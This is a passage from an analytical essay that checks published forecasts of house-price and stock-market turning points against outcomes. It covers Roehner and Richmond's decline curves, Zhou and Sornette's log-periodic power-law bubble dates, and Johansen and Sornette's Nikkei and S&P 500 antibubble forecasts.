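The forecast did well on every line. The last line matters because Roehner does not state whether the prices in his chart are adjusted for inflation, although Richmond, who reprinted it, labels them as adjusted. A benchmark forecast of no change in real prices would have missed the fixed-type index by 29 points, while Roehner missed it by less than 3. He also got the length of the fall right, since the index rose in 2012 and again, strongly, in 2013. Most of the fall came in 2008 and 2009, whereas an α of 1 implies a smooth fall.

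He also specified a result that would show the old pattern no longer held. His chart assumed that prices would peak at 1.76 times their starting level, and he wrote that a peak of 2.5 times would show that big investment funds had transformed the market. The Census Bureau's average price for the West rose 2.4-fold between 1995 and 2006, or about 1.8-fold after inflation, so the peak was almost exactly as high as he had drawn it. By 2011, about three-quarters of the real gain had gone.

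The earlier episode that Roehner extrapolated from is a reason to be less impressed, though. Between 1990 and 1992 the average price of new houses sold in the West fell by 13 per cent before adjusting for inflation, but the Census Bureau's index for a fixed type of house rose by 1 per cent. Much of the fall in the average therefore came from builders selling smaller or cheaper houses. From 2006 to 2011 the fixed-type index also fell, by 21 per cent. Roehner was right about the number, but the two declines were rather different events, even though they look alike in the price series he used.

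Roehner's later descriptions of the forecast are less precise than the forecast itself. In *Analytical history*, Roehner (2017) calls it a prediction of how prices would fall in California, which is only part of the region, and says that it turned out "fairly correct". He also counts a passage from September 2003 as a prediction. In it, he recalled the American housing bust of thirteen years earlier and asked whether it would happen again in the next five or six years. It did, but no outcome could have proved him wrong because he had only asked a question.

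### London and Dublin

Roehner's 2005 paper also forecast a fall in British house prices, but that forecast failed within a year. London prices had slipped in the second half of 2004, and in the previous boom London had turned one or two years before the northern counties, so he concluded that Britain already seemed to be in the downward phase. In Physics World's *Property market set to slump*, he later admitted that he had been convinced of the turn and that London prices had instead risen by 8 per cent in twelve months. He blamed Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, who had given lenders a government guarantee and spent about $2 billion on subsidies for buyers. He said no model could allow for such events in advance.

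Richmond made much the same forecast for London in *A Roof over your Head* in June 2006. He adjusted prices since 1952 for inflation and found clear peaks in 1974, 1979 and 1989. He judged that the market had reached another peak and was already turning down. If it followed past trends, he wrote, prices would fall by 6 to 8 per cent a year relative to inflation for the next four to five years, a total real fall of 22 to 34 per cent by 2010 or 2011.

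London prices kept rising for more than a year. Late in 2007, *UK Regional House Price Growth Sags In The Middle* (2007), from the large mortgage lender Nationwide, reported that the average London price had passed £300,000 for the first time. Nationwide's index is one of the two that Richmond used. In an earlier report in Country Life, Nationwide's chief economist described the spring of 2006 as a temporary weak period in the national market. Richmond seems to have mistaken a pause for the peak, as Roehner had done the year before.

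London prices fell faster than 8 per cent a year, but the fall was short. The Greater London Authority's *London's Economy Today* (2009) put prices in the first quarter of 2009 at 18.2 per cent below those of a year earlier. Different figures, published by Property Week that spring, put them 16.4 per cent below their peak of February 2008. Retail prices were hardly changing, so the real falls were about the same size. Richmond and Roehner later wrote that a new upward phase began in 2010, when Richmond's forecast still had up to a year to run. By the third quarter of 2014, according to City AM's *London house price growth slows*, Nationwide's London average was 31 per cent above its 2007 peak. Retail prices had risen by about 24 per cent over the same period, so London houses cost more than at the old peak even after inflation.

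Richmond expected a hard landing when many people did not, and London had one. But prices started falling more than a year later than he forecast, fell faster than his yearly rate, and stopped falling much sooner than he expected. The Greater London Authority later looked at the city's price cycles since 1969 and found no clear trend in prices alone that would show whether London was nearing a peak or what would follow one.

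For Dublin, Richmond forecast a downturn like London's, perhaps a little later. He was right about the direction, and his timing was better than for London, since Irish prices peaked in early 2007. But prices fell much further than he forecast. On Ireland's official index, Dublin prices fell by more than half by 2012, while five years of falls at 6 to 8 per cent a year would have lowered them by 27 to 34 per cent. However, Richmond drew his Dublin chart in pounds, and the euro rose by more than a quarter against the pound between 2006 and 2011. In pounds, the fall was roughly two-fifths, much closer to his forecast, but only because of the exchange rate.

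Richmond also used Northern Ireland as a contrast, because prices there had risen only moderately and seemed unconnected with the boom on the British mainland. By the third quarter of 2007, it had the fastest price growth of any British region in Nationwide's figures. Global Property Guide's *House prices move up in UK* reports that the average house there then lost 39.8 per cent of its value by the first quarter of 2009. This was a far deeper fall than London's. It fits the rule that prices fall furthest where they have risen most, but a forecaster using the rule in 2006 would have expected the worst falls elsewhere.

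### The authors' own verdict

Richmond and Roehner (2012), in *The Predictable Outcome of Speculative House Price Peaks*, reported that their forecasts differed from observed prices by less than 15 per cent. In the Hong Kong paper they call the forecasts "reasonably successful", which, if anything, understates how accurate they were for the western United States.

A tolerance of 15 per cent in the price level is generous, however, when the fall to be forecast is about 30 per cent. Roehner's American forecast put the price at 73 per cent of its peak after five years. It would have been within 15 per cent of any actual price between 64 and 86 per cent of the peak, so he would have passed whether prices fell by 14 per cent or by 36 per cent. Comparing price levels can also hide an error in timing, because a forecast that starts its fall too early may still match the actual price later, on the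 way down. Comparing the errors with those of a "no change" forecast would have been more informative, and the American forecast would have done much better than "no change".

The successful forecasts of the American, British and Irish falls are also closer to one test than to three, because all three falls belonged to the same international boom and financial crisis. In the 2012 paper, the authors set out four criteria for where their method applies, after they knew how the forecasts had turned out. They then looked for new cases, including Paris, for which they published projections to 2022, and later Hong Kong.

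### Hong Kong, 2016 to 2025

Richmond and Roehner thought Hong Kong would make a cleaner test because its government had, in their view, interfered little with the market. Between 2003 and 2015 the price of small flats in the New Territories rose 3.8-fold after inflation. Prices then dipped in the autumn of 2015. Richmond and Roehner took this as a sign that the market had peaked, and in a paper dated 3 August 2016 they forecast a slump lasting until 2025. They estimated the two parameters for the rise and fall around the previous peak, in 1997, and for the rise to the new one.

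| Side of the peak | α | τ in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rise to 1997 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Fall after 1997 | 0.41 | 16 |
| Rise from 2003 to 2015 | 1.1 | 10 |

They considered the two rises similar enough to expect similar falls, so they reused 0.41 and 16 for the years after 2015. The whole forecast is therefore based on one earlier fall. Five years after the peak, (t − t₂)/τ is 5/16, or 0.3125. Raising that to the power 0.41 gives 0.62, and exp(−0.62) is 0.54, so the forecast price is 54 per cent of its 2015 peak. The same calculation gives 73 per cent after one year and 44 per cent after ten.

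Elsewhere, the paper forecasts larger falls. Its general rule that prices return almost to where they started would leave only a little more than 26 per cent of the peak price. In an appendix, Roehner and Richmond expect prices to fall by 50 per cent or more within two or three years, but their curve falls by only about 40 per cent in that time. The curve also doesn't closely match the Hong Kong fall it was based on. It stands at 51 per cent of the peak after six years, but they say that Hong Kong prices were divided by 2.6 between 1997 and 2003, which would leave 38 per cent.

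The Hong Kong government's Rating and Valuation Department publishes the official index, and Global Property Guide's *Hong Kong's Residential Property Market Analysis 2026* (2026) lists its yearly changes after inflation. The right-hand column below compounds these changes from December 2015. The index covers flats of all sizes. Roehner and Richmond used small flats, but said that the other size classes had moved in parallel with them.

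| End of year | Forecast, as % of the 2015 peak | Official index after inflation, December 2015 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 73 | 107 |
| 2018 | 60 | 120 |
| 2020 | 54 | 124 |
| 2021 | 51 | 126 |
| 2022 | 49 | 105 |
| 2023 | 47 | 95 |
| 2024 | 45 | 87 |
| 2025 | 44 | 89 |

Hong Kong prices were already recovering when Richmond and Roehner finished the paper. They rose by 35.5 per cent after inflation between the first half of 2016 and the first half of 2018. The journal version, *Property bubble in Hong Kong* (2017), came out in the middle of that rise and still had "a predicted decade-long slump (2016-2025)" in its title.

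The index peaked in September 2021 and had fallen by more than 28 per cent by March 2025. The real fall from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024 was 31 per cent. Even so, prices ended 2025 at 89 per cent of their December 2015 level, about twice what the curve gave. December 2015 was a few months after the dip began, so measuring from the peak before it would lower the index figures by several points. The market recovered further in 2026, and by August the index was up 7 per cent on the year, or about 94 in the table's units, although prices fell in July and hardly moved in August.

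A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. If the curve starts from the actual price in December 2015, the sum of its squared errors over the ten year-ends is nearly eleven times that of the no-change forecast, so the forecast version of R-squared is about −9.8.

The later fall was much closer to what Roehner and Richmond had in mind. The same curve, started at the end of 2021, gives 73, 65 and 60 per cent of the peak price after one, two and three years. The inflation-adjusted index stood at 83, 76 and 69 per cent. The differences are all under 15 per cent, so the curve would have passed by the 2012 paper's standard until the end of 2024. It would also have comfortably beaten a forecast of no change. Nobody made this forecast in advance, so Roehner and Richmond can't be credited with it. But it does suggest that the method has some use in predicting how prices fall once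 a decline has begun, and that its weak point is deciding when a peak has passed. Roehner misjudged this for Britain in 2005, Richmond for London in 2006, and the two together for Hong Kong. The American forecast, which worked, left the date open.

### "Minimal exogenous interference"

Richmond and Roehner's Hong Kong forecast assumed "minimal exogenous interference", meaning little disturbance from outside the market, and would no longer apply after major changes in how the market was organized. They did not list which changes would count as major. They also wrote that governments usually intervene in property markets. If any intervention cancels the forecast, a forecast with this condition could hardly fail in any property market.

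The condition can be tested by checking the direction in which an intervention pushed prices, since only one that held them up can excuse the failure of a predicted fall. Roehner and Richmond named some candidates, such as a rescue of bankrupt developers, government purchases of unsold buildings, or relief from mainland China. But the measures that Global Property Guide lists for the years when prices were rising tended to hold them down. In November 2016 the government raised the tax on most property purchases to 15 per cent, sparing first-time buyers. In 2017 the monetary authority restricted bank loans to developers, and in 2018 the government introduced a tax on unsold new flats that stood empty. The government began to relax its restrictions only in October 2023, two years into the actual fall. Political unrest in 2019 and the pandemic in 2020 can't have done much to support prices either.

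Interest rates are a better excuse for the Hong Kong forecast. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so it imports American interest rates, which stayed low for much of the period. But Roehner and Richmond described this link at length, and they argued that interest rates become largely irrelevant in the last stages of a bubble. In the same paper they refused to forecast London because, they said, Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the central bank's large bond purchases made prediction impossible. American policy was at least as unusual, and the currency link made it Hong Kong's policy too, so they could have declined to forecast Hong Kong for the same reason.

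The condition therefore doesn't excuse the forecast's clear failure, since prices rose by a quarter in real terms while the government was trying to hold them down. Roehner and Richmond also apply the condition unevenly. They cite the 2008 financial crisis as a disruption that their predictions cannot take into account, yet the American prices that they count as a success fell mainly in 2008 and 2009. If such a crisis would have excused a miss, it also makes the American result weaker evidence that the market was following its own earlier pattern.

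## Zhou and Sornette's forecasts of house-price turning points in Britain and the United States

Roehner and Richmond's formula could describe a fall in house prices but could not predict when one would begin. The physicists Wei-Xing Zhou and Didier Sornette tried to forecast that date by fitting house prices with a curve in which the end of the bubble is one of the parameters. In 2003 they published a forecast date for Britain, in 2005 one for the United States, and in 2007 a study of Las Vegas.

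### A curve with an end date

The theory starts from imitation, which Sornette and Woodard (2009), in *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles*, argue is often sensible for people who lack the time or information to decide alone. When house prices have been rising, buyers expect further rises and accept prices they would normally think too high. First-time buyers worry that they will never be able to afford a home if they wait. Their purchases push prices up further, which draws in more buyers.

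Exponential growth has a constant rate r, so dp/dt = rp. The simplest way to add feedback is to let the rate rise in proportion to the price, r = cp. Then dp/dt = cp², and the solution is p = 1/[c(t_c − t)], which becomes infinite at the critical time t_c. If the price starts at 100 and r starts at 10 per cent a year, a constant rate takes the price to 165 after five years and 272 after ten. With feedback, it reaches 200 after five years and 1,000 after nine, and becomes infinite at ten. A real price cannot become infinite, so this pattern of growth must end at or before t_c.

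Zhou and Sornette therefore use a narrower test for a bubble than buyers' expectations. They look for growth that is faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate is itself rising. This spares them from having to estimate what houses are "really" worth. The full curve, the log-periodic power law (LPPL), is

ln p(t) = A + Bx^m + Cx^m cos(ω ln x − φ)

where x stands for t_c − t, the time still to run.

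- t_c is the critical time.
- A is the logarithm of the price at the critical time.
- B is negative in a bubble and sets how far the price has to climb to get there.
- m lies between 0 and 1 and sets the acceleration. If m were 1, the first two terms would describe ordinary exponential growth, and a smaller m bends the curve upwards more sharply near the end.
- C sets the size of the oscillations around this path.
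- ω (omega) sets their rhythm. Each oscillation is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω).
- φ (phi) shifts the oscillations in time.

One value of ω that Zhou and Sornette found for Britain, 5.7, gives a factor of 3. The crests might then come nine years, three years, one year, and then four months before the critical time. Sornette and Woodard attribute the oscillations to competition between buyers who follow the trend and investors who compare prices with underlying value, with both groups reacting late. They also suggest that the oscillations may reflect how traders are organized into groups within larger groups.

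The curve has seven parameters. Once a researcher picks trial values for three of them, t_c, m and ω, the formula is linear in the other four (after splitting the cosine into a sine and a cosine), so least squares finds those four directly. A computer then searches for the trial values that leave the smallest errors. Because the result may depend on where the data begin, the researcher repeats the search from many start dates and plots the resulting critical times. The estimated date looks robust if these times cluster.

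That check is weaker than it looks. All the samples end on the same day, and a sample starting in 1994 shares more than 90 per cent of its data with one starting in 1993, so the two should usually agree. The data also contain few oscillations. A curve with an ω of 5.7 completes only two or three of them in the ten years of British prices that Zhou and Sornette used. (Statisticians have criticized LPPL fits on other grounds too.)

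### Britain: the end of 2003, or mid-2004

Zhou and Sornette's *2000-2003 Real Estate Bubble in the UK but not in the USA*, from March 2003, reported "unmistakable signatures" of a bubble in Britain. They used six versions of the mortgage lender Halifax's house-price index, including those for new houses and first-time buyers, with data starting in December 1992. They predicted that the bubble would end by the end of 2003, with either a crash or a change of regime. A revised version lists the critical times from three kinds of fit.

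| Curve fitted to | Critical times for the six series |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the price, one oscillation | 28 November to 27 December 2003 |
| Logarithm of the price, two oscillations | 25 November 2003 to 20 January 2004 |
| The price itself | 21 February to 13 August 2004 |

Zhou and Sornette also tested the dates by moving the end of the sample, which is closer to a forecaster's situation as new data arrive. For all six series, the end date predicted by the curve with one oscillation kept moving later as they added months, while the curve with two oscillations gave roughly steady dates for five of the six. They concluded that the bubble's end was still too far off for the simpler curve to locate.

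Zhou and Sornette preferred the fits to the logarithm of the price. The fits to the price itself scattered more widely and gave a negative m, which makes the price infinite at the critical time, whereas the fits to the logarithm ended at a finite value. But in the one-oscillation fit for all houses, A is 35.89, which puts the index at about 4 × 10¹⁵ at the critical time. The actual index was 643.8 in July 2007 (Halifax, 2007). Nobody expects the curve to hold in the last days of a bubble, but a finite value this large is a poor reason to prefer the fits to the logarithm.

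British house prices rose faster in the first half of 2004 rather than turning at the end of 2003. They had risen by 17.3 per cent in 2003, or about 1.3 per cent a month, according to the figures in Stone (2005), *UK House Prices Continue Recovery in November*. MPA's *Halifax House Price Index* (2004) gives an average rise of more than 2 per cent a month for the six months before June. The Independent's *Continued surge in house prices puts icing on case for rate rise* reported that annual growth reached 22.1 per cent in July, a 14-month high.

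Then growth slowed abruptly. A year later the annual rate was 2.3 per cent, the lowest since April 1996, according to MPA's *Housing market remains steady*. Zhou and Sornette finished their next paper, *Is There a Real-Estate Bubble in the US?*, at the end of May 2005, when prices had been flat for most of a year. In it they wrote that they had identified two potential turning points in the British market, the end of 2003 and mid-2004. The first had come half a year too early, and the second was correct. They did not mention that the second date came from the version of the formula they had judged worse. They also dated both predictions to February 2003, although the charts in the revised version run to April.

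The pause ended almost at once when, as Stone noted, the Halifax index started rising again in June 2005. The index peaked in August 2007 at an average price of £199,612, according to Professional Adviser. That was 23 per cent above the July 2004 figure. The Land Registry's series for England and Wales peaked in November 2007, as IBTimes UK reported. In September 2008, after falling 13.7 per cent from its peak, the average Halifax price was still 6 per cent higher than in July 2004.

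The growth rate therefore turned in mid-2004, but prices themselves peaked three years later. Calling mid-2004 the turning point was understandable in May 2005, but Sornette and Woodard still dated the British bubble's peak to mid-2004 when they wrote in April 2009, which is harder to defend. Someone who sold a house in the summer of 2004 to avoid the crash would have missed all of the later rise, and four years later still could not have bought it back for less.

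### The United States: no bubble in 2003, a peak in mid-2006

In their 2003 paper, Zhou and Sornette found "no evidence whatsoever" of a bubble in the United States. The average price of new houses had grown by 4.7 per cent a year over the previous decade, with no acceleration or significant oscillations. They wrote that this confirmed the view of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had attributed rising prices to low mortgage rates, immigration and shortages of land. In the revised version, they also looked at California, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Their method detected the Californian boom that ended around 1990 but nothing similar in the latest six years.

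Two years later Zhou and Sornette changed their diagnosis. They sorted the states by how far house prices had departed from steady growth, judging by eye because they thought the differences too obvious to need a formal test. Prices had grown steadily in 21 states, at an average of 4.6 per cent a year, and growth had recently accelerated in another 8. The remaining 22 (21 states and the District of Columbia), mostly in the Northeast and West, showed clear faster-than-exponential growth, so Zhou and Sornette classed them as bubbles.

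Zhou and Sornette fitted a simple power law, without the oscillations, to house prices. The fits put the critical time at the start of 2006 for the country as a whole, in the spring of 2008 for the West, and in early 2005, which was already past, for the other three regions. They dismissed these dates because such fits tend to place the end close to the last data point. They then fitted the LPPL to daily values of their "S&P 500 Home Index", an index of homebuilders' shares, up to 6 May 2005. For samples starting after 1993, the critical times clustered around mid-2006. A more elaborate version of the curve gave a wider spread on both sides of that date. They concluded that the turning point of the bubble "will probably occur around mid-2006". Roehner referred readers of his forecast for the western states to this date.

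Zhou and Sornette's forecast of the turning point in US house prices was very good. They posted it on a public archive in June 2005, before any of the peaks described here. In *Analysis of the real estate market in Las Vegas* (2007), they compared it with the S&P/Case-Shiller indexes, which track repeat sales of the same homes. The index for ten large cities peaked in June 2006 and the one for twenty cities in July. One city peaked as early as November 2005, while Miami and Seattle peaked in December 2006.

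The forecast would have been hard to get right by luck. Someone without a model who thought the peak equally likely to come at any time in the following five years would have given it a one-in-ten chance of falling within three months of mid-2006. The Bayes factor in favour of a method certain to be that accurate would therefore be 10. The forecast is still part of the LPPL model's reputation. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), a study of the Iranian stock market, lists the American housing crash among the model's successful applications.

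### When the homebuilders' shares peaked

The homebuilding shares that supplied the date followed a different course, apparently peaking in July 2005. Carey (2020), in *Homebuilder-Related Stocks Have Finally Surpassed Their 2005 Peak*, reports that the S&P Homebuilding Select Industry Index peaked on 20 July and did not pass that level until October 2020. Zhou and Sornette may not have fitted exactly this series, because Standard & Poor's has published several, but other accounts agree on the month. According to Kiplinger's *Builders Hit the Wall*, S&P's Homebuilding index rose by 675 per cent from the start of 2000 to July 2005 and then fell by 18 per cent. The trade magazine Builder put the fall at about 24 per cent by mid-November.

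The data ended about eleven weeks before home-builder shares peaked, but the fit placed the peak about fourteen months after the data ended, in mid-2006. By then the shares had been falling for most of a year. Inman's *Home builder stocks take hit* (2006) gives early-June share prices for two large builders, Pulte and KB Home, that were 41 and 45 per cent below their highs of the previous summer.

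The forecast was fitted to builders' share prices but got the date of their peak wrong, and it matched the peak in house prices instead. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, so builders' shares tend to fall before house prices do. If the shares had peaked in mid-2006, house prices would probably have kept rising into 2007. The LPPL formula doesn't link the two series or predict the gap of about a year between their peaks. The correct date for house prices therefore looks much more like the result of two errors cancelling out than a successful prediction of the end of the housing bubble, so it is weak support for the method.

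### Las Vegas

Las Vegas is in one of the 22 places that the 2005 paper classed as bubbles. Zhou and Sornette studied price indexes for 27 of its zip codes from June 1983 to March 2005. Fits to data from 1995 onwards put the end of the bubble in 2008 or later, and another formula put it in 2007 or 2008. They rejected both results as unreliable and, unlike before, offered no critical time. From the growth rates, they concluded that a short, strong bubble had begun around 2003 and ended in mid-2004, and that growth had since returned to about its earlier pace.

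Zhou and Sornette based their forecast for Las Vegas on seasonal patterns. Monthly growth tended to peak in March, May, August and December, so they projected each index a year ahead using the average growth for each calendar month. They did this analysis in the summer of 2005 and later checked it against data for April 2005 to September 2006. The check they report covers only whether growth rose or fell from the month before. The seasonal pattern correctly predicted this in 480 of 486 cases, and all six errors were in December 2005.

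The score is less impressive than it sounds. The 27 indexes moved almost in step, so the number of independent results was closer to 18 than to 486. Even for a series of pure noise, a forecaster who knows the current value can get the sign of the next change right 75 per cent of the time. More importantly, the signs are those of changes in the growth rate, so they don't show whether prices will rise. Monthly growth of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 per cent gives the same signs as growth of −1.5, −2.5 and −2.0 per cent, but prices rise by about 3 per cent in the first case and fall by about 6 per cent in the second.

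Zhou and Sornette nevertheless took the result as further evidence that the Las Vegas market had returned to a more normal phase. By early 2012 prices there had fallen by more than half from their 2006 level, one of the worst falls in any large American city. The mistake follows from their definition of a bubble, which requires accelerating growth. Under that definition, a bubble ends as soon as growth settles down, even if prices stay as high as the bubble pushed them.

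### A bubble that may end without a crash

According to the theory, the bubble ends at the critical time, when a crash is most likely, but a crash may come earlier or not at all. Zhou and Sornette have to allow for this because, if everyone knew the date of a crash, rational investors would sell just before it. Others would expect that and sell earlier still, and so on, so the bubble could never have started. Investors will hold an overpriced asset only if they have some chance of getting through without a crash. From preliminary work, Sornette and Woodard estimate that chance at about one in three.

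The allowance makes the forecasts hard to prove wrong, because a crash, a plateau, a slow decline and a return to moderate growth can all count as the end of a bubble. The early peak in homebuilders' shares also fits the theory, as one of the less likely early endings. The theory does rule out growth that keeps accelerating after the critical time. By that standard, the British forecast for the end of 2003 failed, since prices rose faster in the first half of 2004 than in 2003.

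A theory with this allowance could still face a fair test if its authors stated the probabilities first. Suppose the theory gives a two-thirds chance of a crash within three months of the critical time, and someone without the theory would say one in ten. A crash would then multiply the odds on the theory by 6.7, and no crash would multiply them by 0.37. Three forecasts in a row without a crash would cut the odds to about a twentieth of their starting value. But neither the 2003 nor the 2005 paper gave a probability, a window around the date, or a definition of a crash, so readers cannot do this calculation for their forecasts.

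### The authors' defence

Sornette and Woodard answer that only probabilistic forecasts are possible, and that people find such forecasts useful for the weather. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands certainty, but weather forecasters have a record that is easy to check because they issue a forecast every day and attach a probability to each one.

Zhou and Sornette also defend their 2003 finding of "no bubble" in the United States. They point out that they did not join the analysts who were already calling the market overpriced, and that the signs of a bubble became visible only in 2004 and 2005. This may well be right on their definition of a bubble. But it means that such a finding offers little reassurance beyond a year or two, whereas their agreement with Greenspan in 2003 suggested more lasting reassurance.

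Ardila Alvarez (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches to Real Estate Bubbles*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Sornette, notes that economists usually look for a bubble by comparing prices with a fundamental value estimated from, for example, rents and incomes. The thesis makes two complaints about this method. During a boom, economists can nearly always find a plausible reason why the fundamental value has risen, and even when they correctly find that houses are overpriced, they can't tell from this when prices will fall. Both complaints are fair and give reasons to want a method like the LPPL, but they don't show that it works.

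Sornette's group has since produced broader tests. Ardila, Sanadgol and colleagues (2017), in *Identification and critical time forecasting of real estate bubbles in the USA*, combined the LPPL with economic variables, tested it on 380 American metropolitan areas, and reported that it could forecast the end of bubbles. Ardila, Sanadgol and Sornette, in *Out-of-sample forecasting of housing bubble tipping points*, compared five bubble indicators on house prices in several countries. Three had significant forecasting power, including two that look for faster-than-exponential growth. Hundreds of areas provide a far better test than one national date, but these are pseudo-out-of-sample tests rather than forecasts made in advance, and most of the areas shared the boom of the 2000s.

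The group's work on Switzerland comes closer to a test in advance. Between late 2012 and mid-2016 it published regular reports on asking prices in every Swiss district. Anyone can check the reports' dates, and Ardila Alvarez describes the series as free of hindsight bias. The reports followed the market from what the group had diagnosed as a bubble into a phase of slow growth. But the theory allows a bubble to end in slow growth, so the Swiss outcome does little to show whether there was a bubble that ended gently or a boom that was never a bubble.

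## Stock-index forecasts for Japan in 1999 and the United States in 2002

Sornette had also applied curves of this kind to stock markets. In January 1999 he and Anders Johansen forecast a recovery in Japan's Nikkei index, which had been falling for nine years. The index rose by half within about a year. In 2002 Sornette and Zhou used a closely related curve to forecast that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, would keep falling until 2004, but it rose instead.

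### A bubble in reverse

In *Financial "Anti-Bubbles"* (1999), Johansen and Sornette argued that imitation can drive prices down as well as up. Investors sell because others are selling. Occasionally they decide that the worst is over and buy, and prices rally before the selling resumes. Johansen and Sornette called such a decline an antibubble and described it by running the LPPL curve backwards. The critical time becomes the start of the decline, and the curve depends on the time since then, so its swings lengthen instead of shortening. For the Nikkei, which peaked at the end of 1989, each swing lasted about 3.6 times as long as the one before.

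They fitted this curve to only the first two and a half years of the decline, and used longer formulas for longer periods.

| Version | Nikkei data, from January 1990 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | to mid-1992 | 7 |
| Second-order | to mid-1995 | 9 |
| Third-order | to the end of 1998 | 11 |

Each step adds one parameter for the time at which the rhythm of the swings changes and another for the size of the change. Johansen and Sornette took the extra terms from the Landau expansion, a series that physicists use to describe matter near a phase transition. They advised some caution about the exact form of the longest version.

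The forecast came from the version with eleven parameters. Johansen and Sornette fixed three of them at the values from the second-order fit and adjusted the other eight. Because those three values came from the same price record, fixing them does little to reduce the risk of overfitting. They also reported that many combinations of parameters fitted about equally well. They trusted the result partly because the two changes of rhythm came 4.3 and 7.8 years after the peak, in the right order and at plausible times.

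But when Sornette and Zhou later refitted the formula to thirteen years of Nikkei prices in *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, they got 143 years for the first change and 48 for the second, which is the wrong order and far beyond the end of the data. Even in the original fit, the second change fell around October 1997, only fourteen months before the data ended. This left little data to support the last part of the curve, which produced the forecast.

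### The Nikkei's rise

Johansen and Sornette posted their paper on a public archive on 25 January 1999. Its text predicted only that the Nikkei should increase as 2000 approached, and the forecast level comes from extending their curve. The following year, in *Evaluation of the quantitative prediction of a trend reversal*, they described the forecast as a rise from 13,233 on 5 January 1999 to about 20,500 a year later. On 3 February 2000 the index was up 49.5 per cent, at about 19,780, less than 4 per cent below the forecast. A forecast of no change from the end of 1998, when the Nikkei stood at 13,842, would have been 30 per cent too low.

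This forecast was made in advance. According to *Market Fluctuations*, a 1999 progress report, a colleague who co-wrote the report had invested in Japan because of the forecast.

Johansen and Sornette made the result sound slightly better than it was. They called 13,233 a 14-year low, but the index had closed at 12,880 on 9 October 1998, so it had turned three months before they published. Measured from the last price in their data, the rise was 43 per cent. They also wrote that the curve had stayed within 2 per cent of the data for ten years. This must refer to the logarithm of the index, because when Sornette and Zhou refitted the formula to the years 1990 to 2000, its typical error was about 9 per cent of the index itself. Two per cent of the logarithm is roughly 20 per cent of the index, which around 20,500 allows anything from about 16,800 to 25,000. The forecast was much more accurate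 than that.

The Nikkei had already rallied twice from about that level, however. It rose 48 per cent, from 14,309 in August 1992 to 21,148 in September 1993, and 56 per cent, from 14,485 in July 1995 to 22,667 in June 1996. Someone who simply expected a third such rally would have forecast nearly the same level as the eleven-parameter curve.

The Nikkei peaked at 20,833 in April 2000, ended that year at 13,786, and fell to 7,608 in April 2003. Part of the fall in 2000 came from a change to the index that April, when its publisher replaced 30 of the 225 shares and brought in many technology companies near their peak. Sornette and Zhou later credited the forecast with predicting two reversals correctly, the second being this downturn. The forecast curve may well have turned down in time, but no fall was predicted in the text of the 1999 paper. Sornette wrote in *Critical Market Crashes* in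 January 2003 that the forecast had held with remarkable precision "until recently".

Johansen and Sornette had said in 2000 that the Nikkei must eventually depart from the curve, even if the underlying model remained valid, because the formula was only an approximation. That is reasonable, but they didn't say when the departure would happen, so it couldn't count against the model even though continued agreement could count in its favour.

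### Where the 19 comes from

Johansen and Sornette accepted that one successful forecast would carry almost no weight in standard statistics, so they used Bayes factors. They assumed that a change of trend from falling to rising had a 95 per cent chance if their model was right and a 5 per cent chance if it was wrong, which gives a Bayes factor of 19. The success would then raise a neutral reader's belief in the model from 50 to 95 per cent. A very sceptical reader's belief would grow almost 19-fold, though a reader who started at 1 per cent would reach only 16 per cent.

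They did not estimate either probability from data. The 95 per cent is the customary confidence level. The 5 per cent represents the pessimism of the time, which they illustrated with newspaper articles by the economist Paul Krugman and a Reuters poll of thirty economists. But the poll was about economic growth, and share prices often rise while the economy is weak. The Nikkei had risen in three of the nine calendar years from 1990 to 1998, which suggests a probability nearer to one in three.

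| Chance of a rise if the model is right | Chance if it is wrong | Bayes factor | Belief starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 83% | 35% | 5% |
| 95% | 33% | 2.9 | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| 70% | 33% | 2.1 | 68% | 19% | 2% |

This scoring leaves out the level, which was the best part of the forecast. If the Nikkei moved at random from 13,842, with no trend and a volatility of 25 per cent a year, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of being within 5 per cent of 20,500 thirteen months later. Under the model, with a typical error of 9 per cent, that chance is 43 per cent, which gives a Bayes factor of nearly 9 in the model's favour. Errors are usually larger on new data than on fitted data, and with a typical error of 15 per cent the factor drops to about 5.

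The forecast is fairly good evidence against pure chance, but almost no evidence against the simple rule that the Nikkei rallies by half whenever it falls to around 14,000, because that rule gave nearly the same prediction.

### The S&P 500's fall that did not come

Sornette and Zhou started from a chart on which the S&P 500 since 1996 looked much like the Nikkei eleven years earlier. They fitted the first-order curve to American prices from about mid-2000 to 24 August 2002, and also tried a version with a second, faster oscillation. They forecast that the market would rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003, fall strongly until some time in the first half of 2004, and then recover.

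One of their calculations uses only the dates of the index's clear lows, which were 4 April 2001, 21 September 2001 and 23 July 2002. The gaps between them were 170 and 305 days, so the second was 1.79 times as long as the first. If the next gap grew by the same factor, it would last 547 days and the next low would fall on 21 January 2004. The index made a lower low on 9 October 2002, 78 days after the third, and on 21 January 2004 it was close to its highest level in nearly two years.

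In January 2003, Zhou and Sornette's *Renormalization group analysis of the 2000-2002 anti-bubble* replaced the single oscillation with a sum of six, chosen to reproduce five sharp drops since August 2000. A rule linked the sizes and timing of the six oscillations, so the new curve had only six parameters, one fewer than before. Its typical error fell from 3.3 to 2.5 per cent. Their forecasts now included index levels as well as dates.

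| Period | Forecast of January 2003 | S&P 500, closing levels |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2003 | A peak of about 1,000 | High of 932, low of 801 |
| Early to mid-2004 | A low of about 650 | Between 1,084 and 1,158 in the first half |

The forecast low was 40 per cent below the lowest close of that half-year. The index averaged about 1,130 over those six months, and it had stood at 910 when Zhou and Sornette's data ended. A forecast of no change would have missed by 220 points, while theirs missed by 480, so the forecast version of R-squared is about −3.8. Zhou and Sornette could now claim a success if they had left out the date, because the index came close to 650 in March 2009, when it closed at 677 after first climbing to 1,565.

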